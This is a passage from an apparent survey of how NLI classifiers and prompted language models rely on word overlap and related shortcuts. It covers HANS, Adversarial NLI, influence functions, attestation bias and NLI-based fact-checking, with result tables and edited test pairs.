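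*MERGE* counts an original as solved only if the model correctly labels a chosen share of its variants, instead of comparing the labels before and after. A model that is right on 90% of the originals would ideally still solve 90% of the originals when *every* variant had to be right. Most models matched their original accuracy only up to a required share of about 50%, and the best reached 58%. The models included classifiers trained for NLI and two language models from 2024, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B.

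The test shows scattered errors more than a general collapse, so a threshold of 50% is not as bad as it sounds. When a model had classified an original correctly, it was also right on 97% of that original's variants. Even at that accuracy, if errors were independent, a model would get all 20 in a set right only 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of the time.

Changes in overlap can't cause these errors, since the overlap stays the same. Some of the changed predictions in the paraphrase tests may therefore come from a general sensitivity to wording rather than the loss of shared words. Verbs were generally harder to replace than nouns or adjectives, which matters for pair B because its two sentences differ mainly in their verbs.

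### From one verb to another

Schmitt and Schütze studied inference between verbs more directly. The two sentences in each of their pairs name the same two people, places or things and differ only in the expression that connects them, so matching words is of little use. On SherLIiC, one of their two datasets, a baseline that relied on shared dictionary forms was usually right when it predicted entailment but found only 8.9% of the entailments.

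In one pair, the premise is "Germany is occupying Côte d'Ivoire" and the hypothesis is "Germany is remaining in Côte d'Ivoire". The label is entailment, because a country that occupies a territory stays there. An NLI classifier built on RoBERTa missed the entailment. The word overlap is 4/6, the same as in pair B.

The team also combined both sentences into a single statement, such as "[hypothesis] because [premise]", and trained RoBERTa to judge whether it made sense. Some versions also used statements that express a *lack* of entailment, such as "It is not sure that [hypothesis] just because [premise]", and compared the best score for each kind of statement. Three of four versions found the entailment that the classifier had missed.

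Schmitt and Schütze suggest that the combined statement resembles texts from pretraining that describe how long an army stayed during an occupation. If so, RoBERTa contained the relevant information, but the classifier didn't use it. SherLIiC provided only 797 training pairs, so the model is unlikely to have learned this inference from them.

The versions that combined sentences predicted entailment more readily than the classifier did. On the SherLIiC test set, one that used handwritten statements of both kinds found 78.8% of the entailments, compared with 66.1% for the classifier, but only 60.9% of its predictions of entailment were right, compared with 67.0%. This tendency may partly explain why it found the missed entailment.

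### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge or low overlap

A classifier might miss pair B because it hasn't learned what an IPO is, because it has learned this but doesn't use it, or because it treats low word overlap as a sign of non-entailment.

Low overlap is a poor explanation for a wrong answer on pair B as written. Among Rajaee and colleagues' pairs with overlap from 0.6 to 0.8, BERT was about equally accurate on both labels, and RoBERTa did better on entailed pairs. A reverse bias should have made both models do worse on entailed pairs. The explanation is more plausible for a looser hypothesis such as "The firm floated on the stock market that year", which shares no words with the premise. But that hypothesis also gives a model more phrases to connect, so a wrong answer could come from the added difficulty instead of the bias.

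Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for some models than for others. A classifier that learned only from SNLI's photo captions would have had little chance to learn about IPOs. In Glockner and colleagues' test, adding information about word relations prevented most of the drop in accuracy, so a lack of knowledge clearly mattered for models of that period. Models pretrained on large text collections have probably seen "IPO" and "went public" together many times. This relation should also be easier to learn than most, because financial glossaries and the SEC's guide state that an IPO is a way to go public, whereas Schmitt and Schütze note that texts very rarely state entailments between verbs explicitly.

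The most likely explanation therefore seems to be that a pretrained classifier has learned what an IPO is but doesn't use that knowledge when it scores entailment. The evidence is indirect, and none of these studies tested IPOs. If few fine-tuning pairs concern company finance, fine-tuning may do little to connect that knowledge to the score.

These causes can also combine. If a model's evidence about meaning leaves entailment and neutral almost equally likely, two unmatched words might be enough to tip the prediction to neutral. The same words wouldn't change the prediction if the evidence about meaning were strong. Average accuracy can't separate these cases. Separating them requires varying how much knowledge of IPOs an example requires while keeping the number of shared words fixed, and then doing the reverse.

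## How to tell whether a failure comes from word overlap

Suppose a classifier wrongly decides that "Norvale Electric opened a plant in Ohio" entails "Norvale electrified a plant in Ohio" (pair A). Word overlap is an obvious possible cause because the sentences share most of their words, but other causes could produce the same error.

### Six explanations for one wrong answer

- The classifier counts shared words.
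- It also counts similar word forms, so "electrified" matches "Electric".
- It responds to topic. "Electric" makes the premise look like a text about electricity, and "electrified" fits that topic.
- It misreads the company name. It takes "Electric" to mean that the firm supplies power, and infers that the firm supplied power to the plant.
- The label is open to dispute, and the classifier chose an answer that some people would accept.
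- The answer depended on chance in training, and another run of the same training would have got it right.

Disputed labels make the cause of a failure harder to identify because people's own judgements can resemble the shortcut. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) found that annotators are more likely to choose entailment when a hypothesis adds very little to what the premise supports. This may explain part of the link between overlap and entailment in MultiNLI. In one MultiNLI pair, the premise is that 58 percent of Columbia/HCA's beds lie empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The gold label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report. McCoy and colleagues consider that label arguably incorrect, and all hundred BERT classifiers they trained predicted a different one.

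Asking annotators to explain their labels helps separate real disagreements from careless mistakes. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a dataset of about 500 NLI pairs built this way. Four annotators gave each pair one or more labels and explained each label in one sentence. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. If most annotators accepted someone's reason for choosing entailment in pair A, the pair would be a poor test of any shortcut.

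Chance affects results more than the average scores indicate. McCoy and colleagues' hundred classifiers all correctly labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs in MultiNLI's development set, and all mislabeled 526. On the remaining 2,763 pairs, or 28%, the result depended on the training run.

A correct answer can be just as hard to interpret. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a visual puzzle in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the bottom shape in a stack. The model instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule gave the right answer, but it would fail on similar puzzles where a shape higher in the stack fills less of its box.

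### Changing one thing at a time

Editing pair A can help tell most of these explanations apart. Some edits should change the label and others should not. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023) uses both kinds of edit to measure how robust a classifier is to irrelevant changes and how sensitive it is to relevant ones.

The edits also have to control for overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) shows why with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the entailed hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis lowers the overlap but also makes the correct label neutral. A classifier that changes its answer could be responding to either change. In the edits below, the overlap stays at 5/6 except where the roles are swapped.

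| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Overlap | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Norvale Electric opened a plant in Ohio. | Norvale electrified a plant in Ohio. | 0.83 | Neutral |
| New name | Norvale Foods opened a plant in Ohio. | Norvale electrified a plant in Ohio. | 0.83 | Neutral |
| New verb | Norvale Electric opened a plant in Ohio. | Norvale wired a plant in Ohio. | 0.83 | Neutral |
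| Swapped roles | Norvale Electric opened a plant for Harwick Foods. | Harwick Foods opened a plant for Norvale Electric. | 1.0 | Non-entailment |
| True entailment | Norvale Electric opened a plant in Ohio. | Norvale opened a facility in Ohio. | 0.83 | Entailment |

The next table gives the label to expect if there is only one cause. It assumes a classifier that counts similar word forms needs a match for every word in the hypothesis. The labels are predictions, not results from a real classifier.

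| Cause of the original error | New name | New verb | Swapped roles | True entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Similar word forms | Non-entailment | Non-entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment |
| Topic | Non-entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Misread name | Non-entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment | Entailment |
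| Disputed label | Non-entailment | Depends on annotators | Non-entailment | Entailment |
| Chance | Varies by run | Varies by run | Varies by run | Varies by run |

The new name is the most useful edit for pair A. If the classifier still predicts entailment for "Norvale Foods", the word "Electric" can't be the main cause, and the five shared words become the most likely one. If the error disappears, the new verb, "wired", helps to show what "Electric" contributed. "Wired" belongs to the same topic as "electrified" but doesn't resemble "Electric", so using it should remove an error caused by word form but not one caused by topic.

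It is harder to tell whether a classifier was misled by the topic or misread the name. One test keeps the word "electric" but moves it out of the name, as in the premise "Norvale Foods opened a plant beside an electric railway in Ohio" and the hypothesis "Norvale wired a plant in Ohio". A classifier misled by the topic should still predict entailment, but one that misread the name should not.

The table includes a true entailment because a classifier that always answered "non-entailment" would pass every other test. *The Model Says Walk* (2026), which tests whether language models take unstated constraints into account, addresses the same problem by using edits that reverse the right answer and scoring the two versions together. With the same scoring here, a classifier would get credit only if it labelled both the original and the true entailment correctly.

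"Wired" is not a perfect synonym for "electrified", so people should label each edited pair again. It also helps to record the model's probability of entailment along with its predicted label. If replacing "Electric" with the new name lowered that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the predicted label would probably stay the same even though "Electric" had clearly contributed.

One set of edits is a small sample. The same test works for "Norvale Digital opened an archive" paired with "Norvale digitised an archive", or "Norvale Insurance bought a warehouse" paired with "Norvale insured a warehouse". A pattern that recurs across many such sets and several training runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

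### Four accuracies and two gaps

With many test pairs, accuracy in four groups summarises the result. The figures here are invented.

| | Entailment | Non-entailment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 95% | 20% | 95 − 20 = 75 points |
| Low overlap | 60% | 95% | 95 − 60 = 35 points |

At high overlap, the classifier wrongly predicts entailment for 80% of the non-entailed pairs. At low overlap, it misses 40% of the entailed pairs. If the groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 67.5%, and neither problem is visible from that figure alone. The HEUR score is 55, the average of the two gaps.

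In these figures, entailed pairs are easier at one level of overlap and harder at the other, so the classifier's preference depends on overlap or on something that varies with it. A general preference for entailment would make entailed pairs easier at both levels.

The 75-point gap is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the 35-point gap. An accuracy of 20% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so the classifier is systematically biased towards the wrong answer. The 60% accuracy on entailed pairs with low overlap could come from a reverse overlap bias, or those pairs may simply need more knowledge.

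Sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap unless the groups are small. With 100 pairs in each group, the standard error of each gap would be about 5 points. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs, which was much larger for some parts of HANS.

Overlap rarely varies alone in real datasets. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do worse on metaphor datasets with longer sentences and less overlap, but because the two went together, their effects can't be separated. HANS also differs from training data in both length and overlap. According to *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, training sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens with only one or two in common, whereas HANS sentences are shorter and share nearly all their tokens. The paper suggests that this difference may explain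 its own classifier's low scores on HANS. The four groups should therefore have similar sentence lengths and subject matter, which is easiest to achieve with edited versions of the same pair.

### Asking people why a classifier failed

People can also look for errors and explain them. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a short passage as the premise and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that a classifier would get wrong. The workers saw the classifier's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. When they succeeded, they wrote why they thought the classifier had failed. Two other people then checked the label, and a third broke ties.

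The first round used a large BERT model, and the next two used groups of RoBERTa models that had also trained on data from earlier rounds. Verified errors made up 18.3% of the examples collected in the first round, 8.1% in the second, and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied texts. The development and test sets contain only verified errors, so a low score on them doesn't show how often a classifier fails on ordinary text.

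The workers' reasons are guesses about a system they could observe only from outside. In one example, the premise mentions the assassination of the journalist Roberto Javier Mora García, and the hypothesis is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia". The classifier predicted neutral instead of entailment. The worker thought the classifier had probably not recognised "laid waste". That is plausible, but the hypothesis also contains other new words, and the worker didn't test whether a more familiar verb would have fixed the error.

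Some workers' reasons explain only why the label is correct. The classifier predicted entailment for the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The worker wrote that such weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat. Overlap may have misled the classifier, since all the main words except "good" occur in the premise, but the worker's reason is not evidence for or against this.

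In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) analyzed the dataset more systematically. A linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development pairs, using 40 types of inference. In each round, 58% to 64% of the pairs required reasoning or facts from outside the text. The share of pairs involving numbers fell from 41% in the first round to 20% in the third, whose passages no longer came only from Wikipedia.

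These tags mark what a person needs to find the right label, which can differ from what made the classifier fail. For example, a pair may require knowledge of dates even though the classifier failed because of shared words. Williams and colleagues left word overlap out of the scheme because a program can calculate it. The tags are also partly subjective. When a second expert tagged 200 pairs, the two experts agreed on whether to use each of the six broadest tags 61% to 86% of the time. The average Cohen's kappa for these tags, which corrects for chance agreement, was a modest 0.34.

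Williams and colleagues also noticed that the crowdworkers often used words such as "probably", "may" and "could" in their reasons, and suggest that the workers knew their expectations might be misleading them. The reasons are best treated as possible explanations to test with edits.

### Tracing an answer back to training examples

Influence functions look for a cause in the training data. They estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing, without training the model again. In simplified form, the influence of training example z on test pair t is

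influence(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the training penalty, and ∇L is its gradient, a list of how much the penalty changes when each weight changes slightly. The matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying the training example's gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far that example shifted the weights, and multiplying by ∇L(t) estimates how that shift affected the test prediction. A positive score means removing the example should make the model less confident in its answer.

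Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied this method to a BERT classifier trained on 10,000 MultiNLI examples. They first tested the scores by removing training examples and retraining. Removing the 10% with the highest positive influence lowered the classifier's confidence by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%.

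They then looked at predictions on 30 HANS pairs. The classifier correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". One of the training examples that most supported this prediction used "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The most influential examples had a lot of word overlap but did not illustrate how passive sentences work, so the classifier may have reached the right answer through overlap.

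To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the training examples for each test pair:

overlap ≈ a × influence² + b × influence + c

A large positive value of a means that overlap is highest among the most influential examples, whether they support or oppose the prediction. The average value of a was 0.00328 for HANS pairs that the classifier labelled as entailment and 0.00330 for those it labelled as non-entailment. For 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, it was 0.00065, about a fifth as large. When the researchers added a negation to the hypotheses of entailed HANS pairs, the value fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and training examples with negation became more influential.

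This is moderate evidence that overlap matters more on HANS than on ordinary text. But the two averages are nearly identical, and if overlap-heavy examples are equally influential when the classifier predicts non-entailment, they may rank highly partly because they resemble HANS pairs. Han and colleagues say that finding a feature in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model exploited it.

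Influence functions have other limits. The theory guarantees accuracy only under mathematical conditions that networks like BERT don't meet. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one test pair took about ten minutes on a graphics card from that period, so at that rate scoring the full MultiNLI training set would take over six hours per pair.

Later results with larger models are mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. In a more controlled test, *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues separated out training text that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and trained GPT-2-type models with and without that text. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact. Similarly, a training example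 with high influence on a test pair might share some feature with it other than word overlap.

### What it takes to say that a model uses a heuristic

A model's behaviour alone may not show that it uses a heuristic, because different internal processes can produce the same answers. A classifier could count shared words, or it could process grammar poorly and predict entailment by default. Either way, it would wrongly predict that "The lawyer visited the doctor" entails "The doctor visited the lawyer".

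The objection is right if "uses" means that some part of the network calculates overlap and passes the result to the output. That claim needs evidence from inside the network. One way to get it is with the vector swaps that Geiger and colleagues, among others, used on NLI models. Another is to switch off the components that seem responsible and compare the effect with that of switching off random ones, as *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) did with attention heads in a study of everyday reasoning.

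"Uses" can also mean that overlap makes a difference to the model's answers. Controlled changes to the input can establish this even when nobody knows how the model reaches those answers. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines shortcuts by behaviour, as patterns that work on familiar data but do poorly elsewhere. In one example, a RoBERTa classifier associated "never" in the hypothesis with contradiction. When it predicted contradiction for MultiNLI pairs containing the word, it was right 99.3% of the time. On Adversarial NLI, it predicted contradiction for 80.3% of such pairs, and its F1 score on them was 9 points below its overall score. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't reveal the model's actual reasoning, and their method covers individual words, not overlap.

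Word overlap is hard to test in isolation because any edit that changes it also changes something else. A new word brings a new meaning, and a longer sentence may be harder to process. Showing that overlap causes a failure therefore requires many different edits that have little in common except their effect on overlap. Researchers should also predict which new pairs the classifier will get wrong, since almost any set of past errors will fit some heuristic.

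For pair A, we could fairly say that a classifier relies on shared words if it kept making the error with new names and verbs, predicted entailment when the roles were swapped, and did so in most training runs on pairs whose labels people agree on. If the error disappeared with "Norvale Foods", that claim would be wrong, even though five of the six words would still match.

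## Word overlap in large language models and fact-checking systems

Most of the models discussed so far learned NLI from labelled sentence pairs. A large language model can also do NLI from a prompt alone. It may never have learned to associate shared words with the entailment label, so its errors have to be studied separately.

### NLI from a written instruction

The request, called a prompt, contains the premise, the hypothesis and an instruction to choose among entailment, neutral and contradiction. The model writes its answer one token at a time. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, give the probability of an answer as

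p(y | P, x) = p(y₁ | P, x) × p(y₂ | P, x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | P, x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

P is the instruction, x is the sentence pair, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. For example, if "entailment" takes two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 for the first and 0.95 for the second given the first, the answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The model has no output layer with one score per label, and its weights don't change.

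A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the pair. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples. A chain-of-thought prompt includes an instruction to write out the reasoning before the label.

A prompted model that was never trained on SNLI or MultiNLI labels has had no training pressure to treat word overlap as a cue for entailment. Utama and colleagues' experiments fit this, since RoBERTa's overlap bias appeared only after fine-tuning.

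Chat models are less clear-cut because their developers train them on many labelled tasks, which may include NLI. Yuan and colleagues found that some models preferred one label even on balanced data, and suggest that overfitting to NLI or similar tasks may be the reason. In a published peer review of their paper, Lituiev (2025) objects that Llama 2 models of different sizes had the same training data but preferred different labels. An overlap bias could also come from ordinary text, where a sentence that repeats the words of an earlier one often restates it.

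### Eight prompted models on HANS

Yuan and colleagues tested eight models on 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS and 3,000 from MultiNLI. Their few-shot prompts contained three solved MultiNLI examples. The HANS columns below give accuracy in per cent on the lexical-overlap part.

| Model | MultiNLI, zero-shot | Entailed, zero-shot | Non-entailed, zero-shot | Entailed, few-shot | Non-entailed, few-shot |
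|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 81.3 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 69.5 | 83.8 | 93.3 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 96.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 76.9 | 40.0 | 66.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 99.0 | 42.2 | 97.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 66.9 | 40.7 | 100.0 | 3.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 75.4 | 41.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

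The zero-shot figures for this part don't support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that language models consistently favour entailment on HANS. The top four models in the table were more accurate on non-entailed pairs, the opposite of what the lexical-overlap heuristic would produce. GPT-4 got every non-entailed pair right, whereas McCoy and colleagues' BERT classifier got 16% right.

The heuristic's narrower versions caused more errors. On non-entailed pairs, GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy was 73.5% in the subsequence part and 80.0% in the constituent part. Gemini-Pro was slightly below chance on both, at 48.6% and 47.2%, and Llama-2-Chat-13B was almost always wrong, at 6.0% and 0.8%. In one example, Gemini-Pro labeled "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" as entailing "The professor recommended the bankers", with an explanation that described the two sentences as syntactically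 identical. An unbroken run of words from the premise seems to mislead the stronger models more than the same words in a new order.

Adding three solved examples had large and inconsistent effects. GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, while the smallest Llama's rose from 40.0% to 75.3%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from the examples. But McCoy and colleagues found full overlap in fewer than 1% of MultiNLI training pairs, so three random examples would rarely demonstrate the heuristic. The examples may just have made some models more likely to answer "entailment".

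ChatGLM3 probably shows this more general effect. With examples in the prompt, it predicted entailment for every HANS pair, but its accuracy on MultiNLI was only 35.6%, about what a model would score by giving the same label every time. The largest Llama is better evidence of an overlap bias because it still scored 57.8% on MultiNLI while getting nearly all the non-entailed overlap pairs wrong. (Asking for reasoning first didn't help uniformly either. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs to 94.0% but lowered it on subsequence pairs to 61.3%.)

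The study also claims that larger models rely more on shortcuts with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Lituiev disputes this, and the table supports him. Llama 2's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell steadily with model size with few-shot prompts (75.3%, 48.5% and 3.6%) but was nearly flat with zero-shot prompts.

The team found a similar problem when they asked models whether two texts were paraphrases. GPT-4's accuracy was 73.7% on ordinary question pairs and 64.2% on a dataset of pairs with scrambled word order, which share many words but may differ in meaning. The other seven models also did worse on the scrambled pairs, and the share of "duplicate" answers rose. The two datasets differ in more than word overlap, so the whole drop can't be attributed to it.

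All eight models date from 2023. The gap between GPT-4's and ChatGLM3's scores shows how poorly one model's score predicts another's, and none of these failures should be assumed to occur in models released in 2026.

### Answers from memory and from word frequency

A prompted model can wrongly predict entailment for reasons unrelated to shared words. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied what they call attestation bias, a model's tendency to accept a hypothesis because it has learned elsewhere that the hypothesis is true. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on the Levy/Holt dataset, where the sentences in each pair name the same two things but connect them with different expressions.

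The researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the connecting expression in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas". After this change, hardly any hypothesis should follow from its premise.

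GPT-3.5 still predicted entailment for 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it had judged true, compared with 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratios for LLaMA and PaLM were 1.9 and 2.0. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, so some of these predictions were correct, but probably too few to explain the gap. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true changed its rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

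Names seem to trigger the memory. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in the original pairs with others of the same type, which left the labels unchanged. GPT-3.5 found 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones.

Relying on memory harms performance most clearly on pairs where it conflicts with the correct label. The table below compares these pairs with those where memory agrees with the correct label. The measure shows how well a model's scores separate entailment from non-entailment, with 0 for random scores and 100 for perfect ones.

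| Model | Memory agrees | Memory disagrees | Memory disagrees, names replaced by placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 46.6 |

All three models did better on the difficult pairs with placeholders such as "location X", which leave a model nothing specific to remember. GPT-4 also did worse when memory disagreed with the label in a smaller zero-shot test, where its F1 score was 5.6 points above a random baseline, compared with 14.8 points above when they agreed.

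McKenna and colleagues also found that word frequency biases the models. General expressions tend to be more common than specific ones, and entailment often runs from specific to general, as from "sprint" to "run". A model can use this pattern as a shortcut and predict entailment whenever the premise's expression is rarer than the hypothesis's. In tests with random premises and with placeholders instead of names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to predict entailment wrongly when the premise's expression was the rarer one. The frequencies came from Google's book counts, which only roughly reflect the models' training data.

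The memory and word-frequency biases are both distinct from word overlap. In the Levy/Holt data, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but the second does not entail the first. The overlap is 4/6 in both directions, so it can't explain why a model gives different answers for the two directions, while memory and word frequency can.

Replacing a name can help show whether a model relied on memory or word overlap. For example, the hypothesis "Google went public in 2004" is true but doesn't follow from the premise "Google hired lawyers in 2004". If a model stops predicting entailment when "Norvale" replaces "Google" in both sentences, memory was probably responsible, because three of the hypothesis's five words still appear in the premise. In pair A, memory can't help or harm because Norvale Electric doesn't exist. Word frequency would favour the correct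 answer, since "opened" is much more common than "electrified", while the five shared words would favour the wrong one.

### Edit distance and accuracy

The newer paper *Metaphor and Large Language Models* tested models on five NLI datasets containing metaphors. A language model then rewrote the metaphorical sentences literally, which usually made the wording of premise and hypothesis less similar. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate model tested. Distance is the average edit distance between premise and hypothesis.

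| Dataset | Distance, original | Accuracy, original | Distance, reworded | Accuracy, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6.1 | 95.4% | 24.2 | 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12.4 | 95.0% | 35.2 | 87.6% |
| FLUTE | 23.6 | 87.5% | 37.2 | 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27.3 | 85.2% | 36.3 | 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101.4 | 90.5% | 108.4 | 88.6% |

Accuracy fell in all five datasets as the distance grew, but this is only a loose correlation. Meta4XNLI has by far the largest distance but the third-highest accuracy, partly because its sentences are about twice as long and longer sentences need more edits. Some rewordings also changed the correct label. One described Chanel's "muse" as a model instead, and a model is not necessarily a muse. Qwen's new answer was right for the new sentence but counted as an error.

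The pattern also doesn't show that Qwen predicts entailment because words match. Figurative-NLI creates non-entailed pairs by replacing a verb with its antonym, so nearly all the words match. A model that followed the overlap heuristic would get most of those pairs wrong, but Qwen's accuracy was highest on this dataset. The drop in accuracy after rewording is more like the missed entailments in pair B, though confirming that would require separate accuracies for the two labels.

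### Checking generated text against a source

NLI is used to check whether a text is faithful to its source. The source is the premise, and each claim in the text is a hypothesis. The system accepts a claim if the model predicts entailment and flags it otherwise. A system that compares claims with evidence can also mark a claim as false if the model predicts contradiction.

Both overlap errors affect fact-checking. If the source says that Norvale Electric opened a plant and a summary says that Norvale electrified one, a model that wrongly predicts entailment lets the unsupported claim through. If the source mentions an IPO and the summary says that the company went public, a model that misses the entailment flags a correct paraphrase. A reviewer can correct the wrong flag, though this takes time, but may never look at the claim that passed.

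The flags are also less useful when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that the checker accepts 20% of those and flags 10% of the supported ones. It misses 10 unsupported claims and flags the other 40, but it also flags 95 supported claims, so about 70% of its flags are wrong. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them.

Errors accumulate when a system makes many comparisons. Yuan and colleagues used an NLI classifier to check language models' explanations, and counted an explanation as inconsistent if any two steps had a contradiction probability above one third. A five-step explanation has ten pairs of steps. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, the classifier would reject about 40% of consistent five-step explanations. For most models, more than half of the explanations failed this check,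 but Yuan and colleagues didn't compare the classifier's verdicts with human ratings, as Lituiev points out.

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at an NLI checker's errors. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 extracted facts and inferences from 30 short texts, and people labelled the results factual, deducible or wrong. A program turned each result into a short sentence, and a DeBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI scored the sentence against the original text.

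| Source of the texts | Extracting model | Factual | Deducible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | GPT-4o mini | 0.959 | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| COPA | Mistral Large 2 | 0.949 | 0.414 | 0.235 |
| SocialIQA | GPT-4o mini | 0.925 | 0.560 | 0.740 |
| SocialIQA | Mistral Large 2 | 0.830 | 0.317 | 0.060 |

The last three columns give the average probability of entailment. Factual statements scored high throughout, but wrong ones ranged from 0.060 to 0.740. The group that averaged 0.740 may be tiny, since the classifier predicted entailment for 85.7% of it, which matches six out of seven.

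One high-scoring statement, "Bar is at", is not even a complete sentence. De Santis and colleagues think the classifier was matching words regardless of whether the statement made sense. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on a few examples they selected. They didn't test whether the score fell when a malformed statement used words that were not in the source, such as "Zoo is at".

In another error from the study, the classifier accepted "girl steals" for a text in which a sales associate accuses a girl of stealing. Only "girl" matches exactly, but "steals" and "stealing" are forms of the same verb, so the error could come from similar word forms, as in pair A. It could also come from treating an accusation as a fact, which is how De Santis and colleagues explain it. The same classifier also made the opposite mistake, giving a high contradiction score to the statement that Jesse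 has homework to do, although the text mentions the homework directly in a clause starting with "even though".

### When the source is about something else

A fact-checking system often has to find its own sources, and many of the sentences it finds are about something else. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built a test for this problem, called RefNLI, in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets and used the search method BM25 to retrieve Wikipedia passages as premises. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, whatever the passages are about.

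Of the 1,143 pairs in RefNLI, the researchers labelled 905 neutral, 66 contradiction and 37 entailment. They labelled the other 135 ambiguous because it was unclear whether the claim and the evidence referred to the same thing. For example, one claim is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the evidence is that "he" made his debut in 2009, which contradicts the claim only if "he" is Khan.

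The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall on the 1,008 unambiguous pairs. The T5 models are classifiers fine-tuned on NLI data. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was prompted with eight examples.

| Model | False entailments | False contradictions | Entailments found (of 37) | Contradictions found (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on five datasets | 95 | 326 | 33 | 61 |
| T5, trained on SNLI | 32 | 676 | 33 | 62 |
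| T5, trained on MultiNLI | 19 | 506 | 32 | 62 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 23 | 67 | 30 | 39 |

The T5 model trained on all five datasets found nearly every real entailment and contradiction, but about 74% of its entailment predictions and 84% of its contradiction predictions were wrong. Gemini made far fewer false predictions but missed 27 of the 66 contradictions.

Most of the false predictions were contradictions, which the lexical-overlap heuristic can't explain because it predicts entailment. A more likely cause is SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. For one pair, all five annotators decided that a black race car starting up in front of a crowd contradicts a man driving down a lonely road. If the sentences described different scenes, the label would be neutral. A classifier trained on this convention will predict contradictions between a claim and an unrelated passage,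 and a fact-checker built on it could reject true claims.

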